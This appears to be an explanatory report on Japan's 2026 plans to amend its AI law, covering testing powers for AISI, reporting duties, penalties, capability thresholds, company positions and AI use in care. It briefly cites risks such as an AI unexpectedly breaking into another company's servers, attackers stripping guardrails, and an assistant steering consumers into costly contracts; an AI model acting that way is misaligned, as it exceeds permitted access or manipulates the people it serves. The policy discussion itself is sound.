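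With an ordinary subscription, AISI's staff could ask a model for attack software and see whether it refuses. They couldn't find out what it would do if an attacker managed to remove its guardrails, or test a model before its developer released it. The bill, as outlined, would widen AISI's role, but officials have not settled how far. A right to test models before release would be the most valuable addition.

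### When companies refuse to answer

A seven-member working group chaired by Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo has been preparing changes to the AI law since 28 October. The members include Naoto Ikegai, who wanted the government to check whether companies follow its guidelines, and Miho Naganuma, who had warned against too much regulation. At the first meeting Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, said the government could no longer treat the matter as a simple choice between stricter and looser rules, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

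Members found several gaps in Article 16, under which the state investigates the misuse of AI and advises companies. The article applies once someone has violated people's rights. One member asked whether the state should also be able to demand a report when there is only a danger of harm. Another pointed out that the laws on particular industries mostly deal with the use of AI. A medical law may apply when a doctor relies on a model, but no such law applies while a company is developing and testing it.

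The best argument for stronger powers came from experience. Officials had already carried out inquiries under Article 16, and some companies had refused to cooperate, 日本時事新聞 reported. Officials did not name the companies or describe the inquiries. The government had three broad ways to respond. Suppose that someone had used a model to attack a Japanese bank:

| Option | What would happen after the attack | Main weakness |
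|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation, as now | Officials ask the provider for information, and it may decline | The least responsible companies are the most likely to decline |
| A duty to report | The provider must tell the government about serious harm | The provider may not notice the harm or may call it minor |
| A power to demand information | Officials put their own questions, with a penalty for refusal | Officials must know what to ask |

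In the outline of 18 November, officials combined the provider's duty to report with the government's power to ask questions. This makes sense because a report would alert the government to the attack, and further questions could reveal its cause. Officials could also ask questions when serious harm was likely but had not yet happened. They would still need enough technical knowledge to recognise a poor answer, so the new powers depend on a stronger AISI.

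### A narrow law with penalties

The working group divided AI by capability and by type of risk, and proposed that the law set binding rules only for highly capable models that pose certain serious risks. These are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes major disruption. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else, including a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

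Kyodo reported that providers of the models covered would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They would also have to prevent it from overstepping its limits, for instance by unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers.

The government would enforce this in steps. If it found a provider's measures inadequate, it would first recommend improvements. If the provider ignored the recommendation, the government would issue an order, and it would penalize the provider only for disobeying that order. It could also penalize companies that failed to report as required. Officials called these penalties "indirect" because they punish a company for defying the government, not for developing or using AI.

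This protects a company that makes an honest mistake. It also means a provider with careless safeguards could cause serious harm, obey the recommendation that followed and face no penalty under this law. One member of the working group raised the possibility of direct penalties, and of emergency orders where public safety is at risk, but neither is among the five items in the November outline. An emergency order would be useful against an attack in progress, since a recommendation followed by an order could take longer than the attack.

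A government panel presented the outline of the bill on 27 November, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Only *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), on the technology site Paktechstan, gives the size of the penalties. According to Faisal, companies that disobey orders could pay up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals could go to prison for up to a year. Officials could inspect companies' premises and publish the names of those that don't comply.

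These fines would be small for the companies. According to a comparison that officials gave the working group, the European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales or 15 million euros, and American state laws such as California's allow penalties of up to 1 million dollars. For a company with yearly sales of 1 trillion yen, 3% would be 30 billion yen, or 300 times the Japanese maximum. Publishing a company's name might therefore deter it more than the fine would, especially if Japanese banks and ministries stopped buying from it.

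### Which models and which companies

Officials have not decided how capable a model must be for the law to apply. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk to society if training it took at least 10²⁵ calculations. California and some other American states set the threshold at 10²⁶. Such thresholds are easy to apply because developers know how much computing they have used.

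But a member of the working group pointed out that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take only about 10²⁴ after three years. It would be just as dangerous but fall well below the European line. The member therefore wanted to measure what models can do as well as the computing they use, which would again require AISI to test them.

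The law would cover foreign services if enough people in Japan used them. Jiji Press reported that officials apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, argued that rules that didn't apply to services run from abroad would unfairly burden companies in Japan that take precautions. Its argument is sound, but the law would be harder to enforce against a foreign company with no staff or property in Japan.

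The working group also discussed the problem of models that anyone can download. If a criminal runs such a model on a private computer, no provider can switch it off or refuse the request. If nobody knows who developed the model, the government has nobody to send an order to.

Six companies gave the working group their views on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm said voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed binding duties such as reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a model's release. It wanted incident reporting limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious harm in Japan.

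The two companies disagree most about timing. A report on past harm helps the government prevent the next case, while a regular risk report could reveal the danger beforehand. Both companies have interests in the outcome, since duties before release can delay a product, and regular reports are easier for a large developer than for a small rival. Anthropic also asked for a system in which several countries accept one test and one report. That would lower costs for Japan as well, provided AISI could check the results.

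At the companies' request, officials promised to align the rules with those of other countries, protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate reports. A company that builds a product on someone else's model might not face the same duties as the model's provider. If a start-up used a large American model in a program for writing nursing notes, for example, the American company would be responsible for making the model refuse questions about weapons. The start-up would still have to make sure, under existing laws and guidelines, that the program didn't invent symptoms.

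The government wants to finish the bill quickly. Faisal reports that the government plans to submit it to parliament's 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in mid-January. The original AI law took full effect about three months after parliament passed it. The amended law may take longer, because officials must set the thresholds for capability and use before a company can know whether it has to comply.

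### The French-hosted meeting and the bid for a summit

Japan can't deal with these risks by itself, since most leading models come from abroad and an attack can come from any country. Takaichi made this argument on 9 November, when she appeared online at a meeting on AI security hosted by the French government. As Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she named cyberattacks and loss of control over AI as new threats. She called for more international discussion of how to encourage innovation while dealing with the risks.

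She also told the meeting that her government would review the AI law. According to 日本時事新聞, Furukawa repeated this the next day and said Japan would use AISI's knowledge to assess risks and share information with other countries. The review supports Japan's diplomacy, because a government that asks others to control dangerous AI needs to show that it can get answers from companies at home.

Takaichi again said that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon, but in November she still named no date. She had the same aim in December 2025, and in July 2026 she asked Onoda to arrange the summit with other countries. Hosting it would let Japan present itself as a link between countries that build the most powerful AI and those that mainly use it. In its second plan, the government offers countries in South-East Asia and elsewhere help with training, rules and models that reflect their languages.

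Japan leads the Hiroshima AI Process, an international AI governance framework it launched in 2023 while chairing the G7. Developers can voluntarily report on their safety work under it. Anthropic suggested counting these reports towards the new legal duty in Japan. This would be practical, but only if developers used the reports to answer the government's questions. A general description of a company's safety policy would do little to help AISI judge whether a particular model can break into a bank's computer systems.

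A summit could achieve more if Japan used it to agree on who may test new models and how countries warn each other about dangerous ones. Such an agreement might give AISI access that a Japanese law alone could not.

### Should hospitals wait for the rules?

The government argues for adopting AI first because people learn by using it. One principle of the second plan is to "try it first", without insisting on a perfect result or on doing things as before. Waiting also has risks. If a care home is short of staff now, a program that saves each carer half an hour may protect residents better than a rule that arrives next year.

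The government doesn't accept that this means neglecting safety. In the same list of principles, it promises to encourage innovation and deal with risks at the same time. The working group's officials also wrote that Japan did not need to change its basic policy of promoting AI, and that it would be wrong to regulate AI development and use in themselves.

Officials of a Consumer Commission panel took the opposite view on timing in a draft outline on 26 November about AI that influences consumers' decisions. They argued that protection must be in place beforehand and can't depend on people noticing that AI has harmed them, 日本時事新聞 reported. A man whose AI assistant steers him towards an expensive phone contract may never find out, so he won't complain, and the government won't learn that it needs a rule.

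Their argument applies even more strongly to care homes. A resident with dementia may be unable to say that a robot handles her roughly or that an AI system keeps missing her calls at night. If the government waits for complaints before writing rules, it will hear least from the people who most need protection.

Yosuke Okada of the AI company ABEJA, who sits on the working group, told the government's expert panel in October that AI can't guarantee safety by itself. For important work he wanted seven safeguards, including security, guardrails, backup systems, monitoring and a way to recover from failures, according to 日本時事新聞. He also warned that when a company combines services from several suppliers, it can't check what happens inside each one. He favoured managing everything on a single platform, which would suit a company like his. However, a hospital that relied on one platform would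 find it harder to change supplier.

Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI, offered the same panel a way out of the dispute. She said that adopting AI is a means, not an end, and that Japan should redesign working procedures and rules together. Before switching on an agent, for example, hospital managers could decide who will check its medicine orders, instead of adding the check after the first mistake.

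The dispute is less serious for most hospitals than it sounds, because most will adopt AI after the new business guidelines appear in March 2027. Generative AI was still rare in medicine and care in 2025, and the government's target is for half of hospitals to adopt AI by 2031. A hospital that waited for the guidelines before starting a risky use would delay it by less than four months.

The rules' weakness is a bigger problem than their delay. Hospitals can ignore the guidelines, and Kyodo reported that the amended AI law would not penalise AI users. The law would make providers keep powerful models from helping terrorists, but it wouldn't require a care home to watch its robots or check an AI agent's work. Existing laws on medicine, care and product safety still apply, although lawmakers wrote many of them before AI could act by itself.

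The government could close part of this gap without another law by attaching safety conditions to its subsidies. A care home that wanted public money for a lifting robot, for example, might have to show that staff can stop it at once and that someone records every injury. The government could set these conditions in the fiscal 2027 budget and the growth implementation plan, before care homes have bought large numbers of robots with public money.
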